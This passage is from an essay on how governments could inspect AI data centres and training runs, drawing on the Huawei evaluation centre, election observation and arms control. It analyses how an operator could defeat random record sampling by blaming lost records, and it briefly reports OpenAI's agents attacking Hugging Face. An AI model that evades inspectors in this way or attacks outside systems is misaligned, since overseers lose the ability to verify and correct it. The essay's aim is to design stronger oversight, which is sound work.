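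The Huawei case suggests that regulators can act against an operator without proving guilt. Huawei had not refused inspection, but the NCSC still advised phone companies to stop buying certain products because it might no longer be able to vouch for them. A regulator could similarly withhold a licence from any AI model that inspectors can't examine, whatever the reason. This threat is weaker once people depend on the operator. The NCSC thought the risk was high enough to justify avoiding all the redesigned equipment, but there were so few other suppliers that doing so would have harmed the networks.

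The operator should not choose or pay the people who check it. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports this, although it changed several things at once. The Huawei centre shows that inspectors paid by the company can still write critical reports if the government vets the staff, controls the work and sees the findings immediately. If a regulator can't afford independent inspectors, those conditions are the next best option. Qualified people will be scarce in either case. The Huawei centre was down to 34 staff at one point in 2019, and new recruits typically waited six months for clearance.

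Finally, the parties should rehearse in public before anything depends on the result. Outside observers found wards missing from Nigeria's portal during a rehearsal, while there was still time to add them. In arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union tried out an information barrier together in their Joint Verification Experiment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero*. For AI, a government could plant false records in a practice data centre and see whether inspectors find them. A rehearsal can embarrass its organisers and show attackers where the weaknesses are, so the organisers need time to fix them before publishing the details.

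### Drawing 150 records

The rule on exceptions can decide whether an inspection works at all. Suppose that a data centre runs 100,000 jobs in a month and publishes a commitment to the record of each one. A verifier then draws 150 records at random and checks them by repeating part of the work. If 2% of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance falls to 78%.

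Now suppose the operator can claim, after the draw, that some of the chosen records were lost. On average, three of the 150 records drawn will be false. The operator says a failed disk destroyed those three, and the other 147 pass. If the operator can do this every time, the verifier will never catch it, even by drawing more records.

The verifier could limit the number of excuses, but a strict limit also catches honest operators. In this table, the cheating operator uses all its excuses on false records and loses no others, while the honest operator really loses 0.5% of its records.

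| Missing records allowed among the 150 | Chance of catching the cheat | Chance of wrongly failing the honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 53% |
| One | 80% | 17% |
| Three | 35% | Under 1% |
| Any number | 0% | 0% |

A better rule would make the operator list its lost records when it publishes the commitment, before the draw. This would not hurt an honest operator. A cheating operator would have to declare all 2,000 false records lost instead of about three, and the verifier could treat the chip-hours behind them as unexplained.

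The verifier should also sample by chip-hour, because sampling by job could easily miss one enormous job among thousands of small ones. In a data centre with 7.2 million chip-hours a month, a forbidden training run of 2 million would use 28% of them. If every chip-hour were equally likely to be selected, ten draws would have about a 96% chance of including that run. The verifier would still need to recognise that the run's record was false.

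### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

At most polling places, officials count the votes at a publicly known time, in front of rivals who can write down the result. A training run, by contrast, can last for months behind locked doors, where everyone present works for the operator and no rival has a right to watch.

Publishing the evidence may also be dangerous. Newspapers can safely print election result forms, but a full record of whether a model can help make a biological weapon might help somebody make one. AI inspectors could publish a verdict without the details, much as election officials publish the count but keep each person's vote secret. However, readers could not then check for themselves that the model is safe, the way they can check an election total by adding up the published counts.

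An AI company also keeps changing its models, whereas an election ends. The Huawei centre had a mild form of this problem with its five versions of one base station. Warheads are a closer comparison to AI models than elections are because their designs are secret, but they aren't updated between inspections.

Power companies, chip suppliers and customers each see part of what an AI developer does. Outsiders can also notice things before the developer does, as when Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI had traced it to its own models. But none of them sees as much as a party agent at a vote count. The election evidence about whom doubters believe probably applies to AI, because it depends more on the people than on what they are checking. But outsiders can't collect evidence about AI as easily as Ghana's parties collected their own copies of the results.

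### Reform first, or technology first?

There is a good case that governments should give an AI regulator real powers, protect whistleblowers and decide who settles disputes about secrecy before they buy verification devices. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both governments are committed to their treaty, and do not consider what happens if one isn't. Venezuela's opposition had excellent evidence but no independent court to take it to. In Britain, Huawei's engineers could repair their code but not change Chinese law.

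Rivals want verification because they don't trust each other's institutions, and those institutions may take decades to improve. Technical work can give them a reason to cooperate in the meantime. Britain and Norway spent three years working on warhead inspection with an independent observer, the non-governmental organisation VERTIC. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) called this "a process of building trust and cooperation". This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the participants were describing their own work and the two countries are allies. Scher and Thiergart add that effective verification has helped bring about international agreements before.

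The Huawei centre shows that technical work can make substantial progress without political trust. At the government's insistence, Huawei and the phone companies began replacing circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. They had dealt with 17% of these by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life. The centre's oversight board called this progress "remarkable" during a pandemic. Britain still kept the ban. The progress gave it some reason to think that Huawei could fix its mistakes, but none to think that the company could refuse an order from Beijing.

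For AI, the quickest improvement would be political. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments willing to admit inspectors can often do without technology that isn't ready. They also warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Work on some, such as data centres that both sides trust, has to begin early, they say. If governments wait for an agreement before starting this work, they may have to rely on visits and cameras for the agreement's first few years.
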